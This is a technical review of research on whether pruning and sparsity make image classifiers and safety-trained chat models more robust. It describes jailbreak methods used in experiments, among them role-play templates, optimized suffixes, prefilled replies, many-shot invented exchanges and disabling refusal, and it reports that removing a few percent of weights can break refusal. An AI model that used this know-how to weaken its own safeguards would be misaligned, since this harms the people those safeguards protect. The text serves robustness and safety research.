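The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images narrowed greatly, but mostly because the sparse networks fitted their training images less well. If the gap was measured at the end of training, robust accuracy at 80% sparsity fell from about 82% to 71% on training images and rose by only 3.9 points on test images. Stopping the dense network at its best point would have raised robust test accuracy by 7.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap shrank by 34.44 points, but the best robust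 test accuracy slipped from 26.93% to 26.66%. The sparsity hypothesis is about performance on new inputs, where the sparse networks were hardly better than a dense network stopped at its best point.

The small dense network had the narrowest gap but also the lowest peak robust accuracy, so a narrow gap is a poor measure of safety. Having few weights was not enough to match the sparse networks' robust accuracy.

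Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two stronger attack programs and with pixel changes computed on other networks, and the benefits remained. All of these attacks make small changes to pixels, so they are more like new programs for finding jailbreak suffixes than a switch from suffixes to role-play.

Pruning adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) pruned these networks and then repeated the adversarial training. When they removed the smallest weights across a whole 18-layer network, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.40% before pruning, 46.56% at 30% sparsity, 49.64% at 60% and 47.09% at 90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, the same method raised robust accuracy from 14.43% to 17.26% at 90% sparsity. But the robust accuracy of a compact network, DenseNet-BC, fell from 44.26%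 to 36.85% on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity.

Wang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect gains. A small change cannot alter the network's answer if its size is below

(score of the chosen class − score of a rival class) / K

for every rival class, where K is the fastest rate at which the difference in scores can change nearby. K cannot exceed a product of the sizes of the weight matrices, and setting weights to zero tends to make those matrices smaller. However, the product is only a ceiling, so lowering it need not lower K itself. Pruning can also reduce the chosen class's lead over its rivals, and retraining can enlarge the remaining weights.

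*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It shows that pruning steadily improves a guaranteed level of robustness. In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which the robot's ordinary performance deteriorated. This is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't cover ordinary performance. A network whose weights are all zero is unaffected by any change in its input, but it can't perform the task.

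### Rare and ambiguous images

Average accuracy can hide large losses on a few inputs. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ImageNet networks at each sparsity level and compared their accuracy class by class. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy was 72.60% and 637 classes were affected. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would be flagged by chance, so the 68 flagged at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of a real effect, while the counts at higher sparsity are stronger evidence. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more, on average, than the others gained.

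Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the dense networks' most common answer. At 90% sparsity they found 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. These images were hard even for a dense network, which classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set.

In a further study, 85 people examined 1,230 images and judged that 43.55% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the lost accuracy therefore meant only that the pruned models failed to reproduce doubtful labels. Hooker and colleagues nonetheless concluded that pruning harms performance on less frequent kinds of image.

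If the same pattern held for refusal, pruning could weaken a model's refusals of disguised requests before it affected its refusals of blunt ones, because disguised requests may be a small and difficult part of its safety data.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A sparse network with the same accuracy as a dense one may be confident about different inputs. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, examined this by imagining a company that replaces a dense classifier with a sparse one. The company accepts an answer when the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the image to a person for review. Kim set the threshold so that the dense network would send about 10% of images to review, and used the same threshold for the sparse network. Kim counted a group of sparse networks as matched if each one's accuracy on clean images was within 1.5 percentage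 points of its dense equivalent's.

Replacing the dense network with a lottery ticket reversed 7 to 10% of the decisions to accept or review. With an 18-layer network at 80% sparsity, accuracy fell only from 94.53% to 94.39%, but 8.47% of the decisions changed. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network, the ticket was more accurate than the dense network (97.94% against 97.49%), yet 9.69% of the decisions changed. The two networks gave different labels for only 2.5% of images.

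Such reversals are possible because accuracy depends only on which label is most probable. If the threshold is 0.80 and confidence in "cat" drops from 0.81 to 0.79, the answer is the same but the image now goes to review. Kim proved that two networks can agree on every label and still differ on any given share of these decisions. A second result limits the damage. For any ε, the share of reversed decisions is at most

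(share of inputs whose dense confidence is within ε of the threshold) + (share whose confidence moves by more than ε).

Small shifts in confidence therefore matter most when many inputs lie near the threshold.

A reversed decision may be no worse than the original, and sparsity may not be the main cause. Kim did not train a second dense network for comparison, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. One of Kim's comparisons suggests this. At 80% sparsity, two methods that pruned the finished dense network and fine-tuned it at a low learning rate reversed 3.2% and 3.7% of decisions, while a ticket trained from the start reversed 8.5%. The accuracy of all three was within 0.2 points of the dense network's. Kim also tried choosing the network whose overall behaviour was closest to the dense network's from a pool of trained sparse networks. In the main comparison at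 80% sparsity, this left the share of reversed decisions almost unchanged, at 8.54%.

Other measures of confidence improved in one network and worsened in another. In the 18-layer network at 50% sparsity, calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, fell by 0.30 points. The network also became better at recognizing images from outside its ten classes. At a setting that caught 95% of these images, its false alarm rate on ordinary images fell by 9 percentage points. In a smaller network, WideResNet-28-2, at 80% sparsity, calibration error rose by 0.71 points, the false alarm rate rose by 18 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.17 points.

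Accuracy on corrupted images declined more steadily. These are Kim's averages for lottery tickets in the 18-layer network:

| Sparsity | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 94.62% | 65.71% |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% |
| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% |
| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% |

At 80% sparsity, the loss on corrupted images was about ten times the loss on clean ones. This conflicts with the gains that Diffenderfer and colleagues reported for rewinding. They pruned their tickets over repeated rounds and returned them to weights from early in training, whereas Kim pruned once and returned to the original random weights. That may explain the conflict, although Kim's two-round version also lost about a point. Kim also did not find that tickets were consistently more robust than fine-tuned networks. In one comparison at 80% sparsity,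 the ticket lost 1.15 points and the network pruned in one step and then fine-tuned lost 0.56. In another, the ticket lost 0.92 and the fine-tuned network lost 1.19.

### When pruning helps

The effect of a given sparsity level depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of its task. At 80% sparsity, Kim's 18-layer network had 2.24 million active weights and lost 1.57 points on corrupted images, while WideResNet-28-2 had 0.30 million and lost 3.54 points. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise found that very sparse networks made by the methods that never train weights were more robust when the original network was larger. Hooker and colleagues found that 90% sparsity significantly affected two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but well over half of the ImageNet classes. Pruning works best when it removes capacity that the task does not need, and a network's accuracy on familiar data may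 not show when no spare capacity is left.

Training matters at least as much as pruning. Wang and colleagues found that pruning alone did not reliably produce robust networks, and that repeating adversarial training afterwards usually helped. But adversarial training may also reduce the benefit of sparsity. For linear models, training against small changes to every input amounts to an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights. If something similar holds for deep networks, it would explain why sparsity barely changed the best robust accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured. The hopping-robot experiments are a partial exception, since pruning helped with and without adversarial training.

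Good accuracy on naturally corrupted images is poor evidence that a network will resist attackers. A benchmark of blurred and foggy images tests every network on the same images, so a network can improve its score just by making fewer mistakes on average, but an attacker can search for the mistakes that remain.

### From classifiers to refusal

A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label is known in advance, but rewording a request can change the correct response. For example, "How do I get into my neighbour's house?" calls for a different response if the neighbour has asked the user to feed their cat. The image results also don't measure over-refusal, because a classifier can't improve its accuracy by giving every image the same label.

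The attacks also differ in how much they change the input. Adversarial training on images keeps each perturbation within a fixed bound ε, and the attacked picture looks almost identical to the original, whereas a role-play framing may share almost no words with the plain request.

The third difference is that most of these classifiers learned a single task from random weights. Rewinding a chat model to its random weights would erase its pretraining, which developers would then have to repeat. Pruning a finished chat model takes less compute, but it more closely resembles the traditional methods that did badly in the tests by Diffenderfer and colleagues.

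As a compromise, developers could run safety training, choose which weights to prune, reset the rest to their pretrained values, and repeat the safety training. Kim did the equivalent with pretrained image networks, with mixed results. At 50% sparsity, accuracy on noisy images rose by 0.68 points in ConvNeXt-Tiny and fell by 0.69 points in ViT-Tiny, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models. At 80% sparsity, ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy at identifying flowers in ordinary photographs fell from 98.24% to 68.18%.

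## Jailbreak tests on pruned chat models

Hasan and colleagues presented the first direct test of the sparsity hypothesis on chat models at a workshop in November 2024. They pruned three finished models without further training, so these networks, unlike lottery tickets, were dense when they learned their task.

### How WANDA chooses weights

The simplest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Hasan and colleagues used WANDA (pruning by weights and activations), which also considers how large each weight's input tends to be. To measure this, developers run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. The weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, gets the score

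S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all the calibration tokens. For each output, WANDA sets the s% of incoming weights with the lowest scores to zero.

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 2, while another is 0.1 and its input has a norm of 20. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight before the 0.5 weight. WANDA would do the reverse, because it gives the 0.5 weight a score of 1 and the 0.1 weight a score of 2. Input norms depend on the calibration text, so the choice of text affects which weights WANDA keeps.

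### The first test

The three models, LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each have about seven billion parameters. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training and was the only one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer.

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as misinformation and cybercrime. They put each task into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. Four templates used role-play, three were meant to shift the model's attention to another activity, and three used claims of special privileges. In the main experiments, they pruned only the attention layers, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. These layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so 20% attention sparsity removes about 6% of all its weights.

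Moderate pruning raised LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. The gain peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than the unpruned version. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

Hasan and colleagues concluded that pruning helps most when a model already has strong safety training. That would fit the hypothesis, since a model with little refusal behaviour has little to generalize. But Mistral's refusals may instead have stayed the same because pruning barely affected the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises when pruning damages the model. At 30% sparsity, Hasan and colleagues measured a rise on Wikipedia text of 4.6% in LLaMA-2 and 3.8% in Vicuna, but only 0.1% in Mistral. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

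The result also depends on a choice Hasan and colleagues made after seeing the data. For LLaMA-2, they compared pruning the attention layers, the MLP layers (the other main layers) and all layers together. Attention pruning at 20% did best, but they had no separate set of prompts to confirm this. The 2,250 prompts also reuse the same ten templates, so they cover many harmful requests but few kinds of attack. It is unclear which of these attacks LLaMA-2's developers had already covered in training.

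Two more tests on LLaMA-2 gave weaker results. One used an optimization program to search for suffixes that would make the model answer ten harmful requests. The other put requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into the ten templates. The table shows both results, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Sparsity | Successful suffix attacks, out of 10 | AdvBench refusals, out of 5,720 | GSM8K accuracy |
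|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 5,699 | 19.71% |
| 10% | 5 | 5,704 | 17.82% |
| 20% | 4 | 5,706 | 18.20% |
| 30% | 0 | 5,695 | 15.47% |
| 40% | 4 | not tested | not tested |

Hasan and colleagues reported that the fall from four successful suffix attacks to none was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. That figure matches a test based on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for ten prompts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about 0.09, and correcting for the four sparsity levels tried would raise it further. The drop came at 30% sparsity, where refusals of the hand-written jailbreaks had fallen, and it disappeared at 40%. Hasan and colleagues suggested that stronger attacks need stronger regularization, but chance could produce the same pattern.

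On AdvBench, the best pruned model refused seven more requests than the dense one, a gain of 0.12 percentage points. If the prompts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The dense model already refused 99.6% of these requests, which left almost no room for improvement.

A loss of ability probably does not explain the main gain at 20% sparsity. Most benchmark scores changed by less than a point or so, and Hasan and colleagues did not count failed answers as safe. But the study did not test harmless requests that look harmful or that use the same ten templates, so the result would have been the same if pruning had only made the model more likely to refuse anything in an odd format.

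### Is regularization the cause?

Hasan and colleagues attributed the gain to regularization, citing evidence from attention patterns, perplexity and a simulated regression.

In the pruned LLaMA-2, attention was sharper, meaning that each token drew on fewer earlier ones. To find out whether the template distracted the model from the harmful task, Hasan and colleagues calculated

(attention from task tokens to task tokens) / (all attention from task tokens),

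summing over every prompt, layer and attention head. This share rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, just as the refusal rate did.

The matching peaks are suggestive, but they come from only four sparsity levels in one model. Pruning attention layers is also likely to change attention whether or not it affects refusal. Overall sharpness levelled off at 20% sparsity, so it cannot explain the decline in refusals at 30%. Repeating the measurement in Mistral would help test this explanation, which would be weaker if attention shifted towards the task without an increase in refusals. A more direct test would be to sharpen the dense model's attention without removing any weights.

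Hasan and colleagues compared perplexity on each task alone with perplexity on the same task inside a jailbreak template. When the dense and 20% sparse models had equal perplexity on the plain task, the sparse model had higher perplexity than the dense model on the jailbreak version. They took this as a sign that pruning had made the model better at detecting artificial text. But WANDA keeps the weights that matter most for its calibration text, so higher perplexity on very different text could instead come from damage caused by pruning.

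Surprising inputs do not reliably lead to refusal either. Optimized suffixes often look like gibberish, yet they succeeded as often against the model at 20% sparsity as against the dense model. If surprising inputs did cause refusal, the model could also refuse harmless requests in unusual formats.

The regression simulation used many correlated inputs to predict one output. Hasan and colleagues fitted ordinary least squares, removed the 30% of coefficients with the lowest WANDA scores, and compared errors on new data. They ran 60 trials for each of 12 combinations of noise, correlation and number of inputs. Pruning significantly reduced the error in nine combinations, though mostly by very little. With 20 inputs, low noise and high correlation, for instance, the error fell from 1.48 to 1.45.

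They described this as better generalization across domain shifts, but they generated the training and test data by the same process, with the same true coefficients, so the simulation tests ordinary overfitting rather than a shift. The size of the errors is also puzzling, because ordinary least squares with 20 inputs, 1,000 training examples and a noise variance of 0.04 should have a test error of about 0.04. The simulation may not have worked as described.

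### The same sparsity with different weights removed

If sparsity helps by reducing capacity, models with the same share of weights removed should behave somewhat alike. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of removing the same share of a model. All three skip input channels, which are whole columns of a weight matrix. Ordinary probe pruning first runs a small part of the input through a few layers and uses the result to decide which channels matter least. Random pruning picks channels at random, regardless of their importance.

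Their own method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, adds a safety check. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, record how active each channel is on harmful, harmless and general text.
2. When new prompts arrive, measure the channels' activity on a small part of the input.
3. If the activity looks more like the harmful record than the harmless one, keep a reserved group of the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.
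4. Fill the remaining places with the channels that have the highest ordinary importance scores.

The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time with the alignment-aware method, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random pruning. For the other two models, Patel and colleagues gave only relative gains in the text. In what appears to be Qwen2.5-14B (the text repeats Llama-2's name), the refusal rate with the alignment-aware method was 37% higher than with ordinary probe pruning and 61% higher than with random pruning. In Gemma-3-12B, the gains were 13% and 48%.

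In each model, three versions with the same pruning ratio had clearly different refusal rates. A study that compares one pruned model with one dense model therefore tests both the level of sparsity and the rule for choosing which weights to remove. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, WANDA may have happened to keep the weights that support refusal and remove some that support compliance, which could raise refusals without any general benefit from having fewer weights.

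Patel and colleagues did not report the unpruned models' refusal rates, but they did compare the pruned models' decisions with the unpruned models'. Measured against the unpruned Llama-2's decisions, ordinary pruning at a ratio of 0.3 gave a false acceptance rate of 31.3%, and alignment-aware pruning gave 25.4%, so alignment-aware pruning reduced the harm but did not remove it. Overall agreement with the unpruned model, on harmful and harmless prompts together, was 74.1% with alignment-aware pruning and 62.4% with ordinary pruning, so the alignment-aware method did more than make the model refuse everything.

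These results are limited evidence about unseen attacks, because the activity records came from other prompts in the same WildJailbreak dataset. The method also chooses which channels to skip again for each batch of prompts, and in that respect it is more like a mixture of experts than a network with permanent zeros.

Calibration data can have a similar effect under ordinary weight pruning. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity. They calibrated WANDA on either harmful requests paired with refusals or general instructions with safety-related prompts removed. They then measured attack success on 100 AdvBench requests, with and without optimized suffixes.

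| Model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, suffixes | Similarity to original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 1 |
| Llama-2, WANDA on refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.351 |
| Llama-2, WANDA on general text | 17% | 24% | 0.539 |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 0.337 |
| Llama-3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Llama-3, WANDA on refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.732 |
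| Llama-3, WANDA on general text | 4% | 13% | 0.902 |

Every pruned model was more vulnerable to suffixes than its dense original. The two WANDA versions of Llama-2 answered plain requests at the same rate, but suffixes worked almost twice as often on the one calibrated on general text. Measuring refusal of plain requests alone would have missed this difference. Chhabra and Khalili counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the successes may be incoherent replies.

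The last column gives the similarity between a model's refusal direction before and after pruning. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and a similarity of 1 means that pruning left it unchanged. Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning shifted the direction, while quantization, which stores weights less precisely without removing any, hardly changed it. They concluded that the shift explains why pruned models are less safe.

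But that pattern does not hold within their WANDA results. In both Llama models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on general text, yet left the model better protected against suffixes. In some cases, Chhabra and Khalili also took the new direction from a different layer or token position than the original, which may partly explain a low similarity. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how well refusal survives pruning.

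*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restored neurons after pruning instead of protecting them beforehand. In models that take images as well as text, restoring a small number of safety-critical neurons usually recovered more than 27% of the safety lost to pruning.

### Heavier pruning and over-refusal

Hasan and colleagues got their gain by removing a small share of one model's weights, whereas most later evaluations removed half. *UniComp* covers two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measures jailbreak resistance, refusal of direct harmful requests and over-refusal separately. The pruning methods were WANDA and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Each method removed half the weights, either with no fixed pattern or in a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four so that graphics chips can run the model faster.

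The table shows the WANDA results. Higher is better in every column, and the over-refusal column measures how well a model handles harmless questions that look harmful.

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal of direct harmful requests | Over-refusal test | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dense | 86.97 | 86.97 | 57.00 | 76.80% |
| Llama, 50% sparse | 90.97 | 77.85 | 61.50 | 19.48% |
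| Llama, 2:4 pattern | 90.97 | 59.54 | 65.00 | 4.40% |
| Qwen, dense | 86.97 | 90.97 | 54.00 | 86.66% |
| Qwen, 50% sparse | 35.00 | 85.86 | 51.50 | 75.82% |
| Qwen, 2:4 pattern | 81.94 | 83.82 | 44.00 | 39.42% |

The Llama comparison is not a fair test of the sparsity hypothesis, although the Llama results appear to support it and the Qwen results appear to contradict it. The pruned Llama had lost most of its mathematical ability and refused fewer direct harmful requests than the dense model, and a fair test must hold both equal. The pruned model's better over-refusal score may also be part of a general decline in refusing.

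The jailbreak scores are unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with human raters on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses. Several scores also repeat across unrelated results. A score of 86.97 appears for both dense models on jailbreaks and for dense Llama on direct requests, and 90.97 appears for both pruned Llamas on jailbreaks and for dense Qwen on direct requests. Scores should rarely match to two decimal places in tests with hundreds of prompts, so some may be copying errors.

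The scores for direct requests are more trustworthy because the judge agreed with human raters on all 13 examples. They fell in all eight pruned models, four made with WANDA and four with SparseGPT. An overall safety score can mask this decline. *UniComp* averages the three safety measures relative to the dense model, and Llama at 50% WANDA sparsity scored 100.67% on that average even though its refusal of direct harmful requests had fallen by nine points.

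How much general ability a compressed model retained also did not predict how much safety it retained. Across 17 combinations of compression method and model, the rank correlation between the two was −0.04, so some models that did well on ordinary benchmarks had lost much of their safety, while others had kept it.

Results for the 2:4 pattern again show that two models with equal sparsity can behave differently. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* found that this pattern did worse on safety than pruning without a fixed pattern. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured robustness to altered text and unfamiliar kinds of input, but not refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, WANDA lowered the robustness score from 71.62% to 61.04%. The score was 57.29% with a 4:8 pattern and 47.27% with a 2:4 pattern, although both patterns remove half the weights.

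Incoherent output makes heavily pruned models harder to assess. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separated genuine refusals from incoherent failures and harmful answers in models that take images as well as text. WANDA pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals, with an abrupt change between 30% and 50% sparsity.

Patel and colleagues found a similar problem when measuring toxicity, or offensive language. Toxicity fell at high pruning ratios, but they warned that pruning might have made the text flatter and less coherent instead of safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing 3% of weights uniformly in one pass made a model modestly safer but left it with a usefulness score of 2.70, compared with 7.95 for a model trained with DPO.

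### What pruning removes

The regularization argument holds only if pruning removes incidental cues before the features that identify harm. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined which features survive, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They trained one autoencoder on the dense model and another on the pruned model, then counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in both.

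Rare features survived far more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Pruning had badly damaged that model, raising its perplexity to about five times the dense level. But the pattern also held in Llama 3.2 1B after 30% WANDA pruning, which raised perplexity by only about a fifth: 95.7% of the rarest features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most common.

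If pruning does spare rare features, it may leave many incidental cues in place, such as the wording of a particular jailbreak in the safety data, which is probably a rare feature. Features that detect unusual kinds of harm could also survive, so the finding does not show whether pruning would improve refusal. It also seems to conflict with evidence from image classifiers that pruning does the most damage on rare and difficult inputs.

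The way Borobia and colleagues trained the autoencoders may have exaggerated the result. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. The comparisons between dense and pruned models appear to have used the same starting point for both. A rare feature changes little during training because few examples activate it, so its two copies may match only because both stayed close to that shared starting point. Comparing autoencoders with different starting points would show how much of the pattern remains.

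Whether a feature survived pruning also had little to do with its importance. Borobia and colleagues deleted features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Deleting the features with the closest matches after pruning had almost the same effect as deleting those with the poorest, with differences of at most 1.2%. Pruning could therefore preserve a feature without preserving a behaviour that depends on it. The study used models of one or two billion parameters and included no jailbreak tests, so any link to refusal is indirect.

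### Models that are sparse from the start

A model that is sparse throughout training, such as a lottery-ticket network, would be a fairer test of the hypothesis than one pruned afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained with most weights forced to zero, but the purpose was to help researchers trace how the models work.

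The researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of several simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely impaired the model's performance on the task, even when the rest of the network was left intact.

If refusal formed in the same way, it might depend on very few parts of the model. That would make it easier to inspect but also easier to disable, whether or not it generalized well to new prompts. But refusing harmful requests is much more complex than the tasks in these experiments, so the refusal circuit might not be small.

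No one appears to have published a test of unseen attacks on a safety-trained model that was sparse from the start. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies a sparse model trained on code and a matched pair, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. It aims to explain what single weights do. The ideal test needs a matched pair like this, but models trained on simple stories are unlikely to understand realistic jailbreaks.

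Larger pairs could meet that need if researchers kept the sparse model's zero weights at zero during refusal training. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using linear maps called bridges to translate between the two models' activations. A bridged pair would be useful for studying how a dense model refuses but a poor test of the hypothesis, because the sparse model could learn the dense model's reliance on incidental cues.

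## Removing parameters to find what refusal and harmful answers depend on

Developers usually prune a model so that it takes less compute to run, and any change in its refusals is a side effect. Researchers can also prune a model to find out which parameters a behaviour depends on. They set the parameters that the behaviour seems to depend on to zero, then check whether it disappears while other behaviours remain.

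If removing parameters makes a behaviour disappear, the behaviour depended on them, though it may depend on others too. If the behaviour survives, the removed parameters may still have contributed to it, because others may do the same job. In the earlier toy network with refusal spread across ten units, all ten contributed, but deleting any one of them made no difference. Deleting enough parameters will also stop any model from doing anything, so experimenters need to show that general ability survived and that deleting the same number of other parameters does not have the same effect.

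### Refusal rests on few weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama-2 Chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Removing under 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. They counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those replies may have been useless to an attacker.

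Wei and colleagues also removed the weights that mattered least for refusal. This made the model slightly harder to jailbreak, both when an attacker changed how the model chose its words and when they added an optimized suffix. The suffix result is weaker evidence because the researchers had computed the suffixes in advance, and, as they noted, a suffix found on the original model may not transfer to a modified one. Removing weights at random did much worse, reducing both safety and general ability by the time 10% of the weights were gone.

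If some weights work against refusal, a sparser model without them could resist attacks better, as the sparsity hypothesis predicts. But if refusal depends on 3% of the weights, pruning that happens to remove those weights could destroy it. That would help explain why Patel and colleagues measured such different refusal rates in models pruned by the same amount.

A part that a model needs for refusal can also become unnecessary after fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusal, so Wei and colleagues tried freezing the weights most relevant to safety while they fine-tuned. With 50 training examples, the attack success rate reached 91% when they froze nothing and 85% when they froze two-thirds of the weights. They suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original ones.

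### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer after it fails to refuse.

They began with harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For each pair, the loss L is −log p(answer | request), which is high when the model finds the answer improbable. Each weight W then gets the score

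I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). Suppose a weight is 0.2 and the rate is −3. Its score is −0.6, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer a little over half as probable as before. (Real weights have far smaller effects individually.) A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce harmful answers.

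Many such weights also help to produce ordinary answers. To protect general ability, Orgad and colleagues made a second ranking from ordinary instructions and removed only the set difference

(top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for ordinary answers).

The second ranking used the absolute value of the score, so it protected any weight with a strong effect in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates for removal were the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, and the protected set was the top 0.07% for ordinary answers.

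The requests came from AdvBench, with 412 used to score the weights and another 100 to choose p and q. The method removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

### Testing one edit against many attacks

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models mainly on HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests. They used its categories for malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content, and attacked the models with eight jailbreaks. They had also used two of these jailbreaks when preparing the edit: disabling the model's refusal, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The others are closer to unseen attacks. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1, for five of them before and after pruning.

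| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | ineffective before pruning | ineffective before pruning |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Encoded request | model could not decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| 256 invented exchanges before the request | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
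| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

A single pruning edit, made without examples of these attacks, reduced harmful answers under all of them. For Llama, it was least effective against invented exchanges in which an assistant appears to have already complied with harmful requests. On a third collection, HarmBench, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.133 to 0.004 with four such exchanges, but with 16, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.245 against 0.218.

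Pruning also worked less well on new requests when the attack was very strong. With refusal disabled and the reply prefilled, pruning could lower all three models' scores by at least 82% on the AdvBench tuning requests, while reducing accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five points. On HEx-PHI, the pruned Llama still scored 0.35 under the same attack, down from 0.67, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. Part of the benefit was probably specific to the kinds of request in AdvBench.

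Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. When Orgad and colleagues removed random weights of similar size, taking the same number from each part of the model, harmfulness and general ability hardly changed. They also tried keeping the highest-ranked weights and removing the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers less than removing the highest-ranked weights did, especially under the strongest attack. However, when they used the same method to try to remove factual knowledge, harmful answers declined too, so the method does not neatly isolate the behaviour it targets.

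The random control also limits what we can conclude from the study about sparsity. A model that keeps 99.999% of its weights has almost as much capacity to represent incidental cues as before, so a loss of capacity can't explain the improvement.

Pruned models often went back to refusing even when the attacker had written the start of their reply, but refusal did not account for all of the improvement. On the tuning requests with these prefilled replies, the share of responses that refused or added a warning rose from 35% to about 60% in Llama and from 87% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 87% to 88% in Qwen2.5-32B. When the researchers also disabled refusal, pruned models often wrote repetitive or incoherent text. StrongREJECT scores such text 0, so the lower scores overstate how much refusal improved.

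### From one kind of harm to another

A model might use different weights for writing malware and for writing hate speech. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one category of harm, then tested the pruned model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both categories. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data would not be used to choose the weights if the test category was privacy violations.

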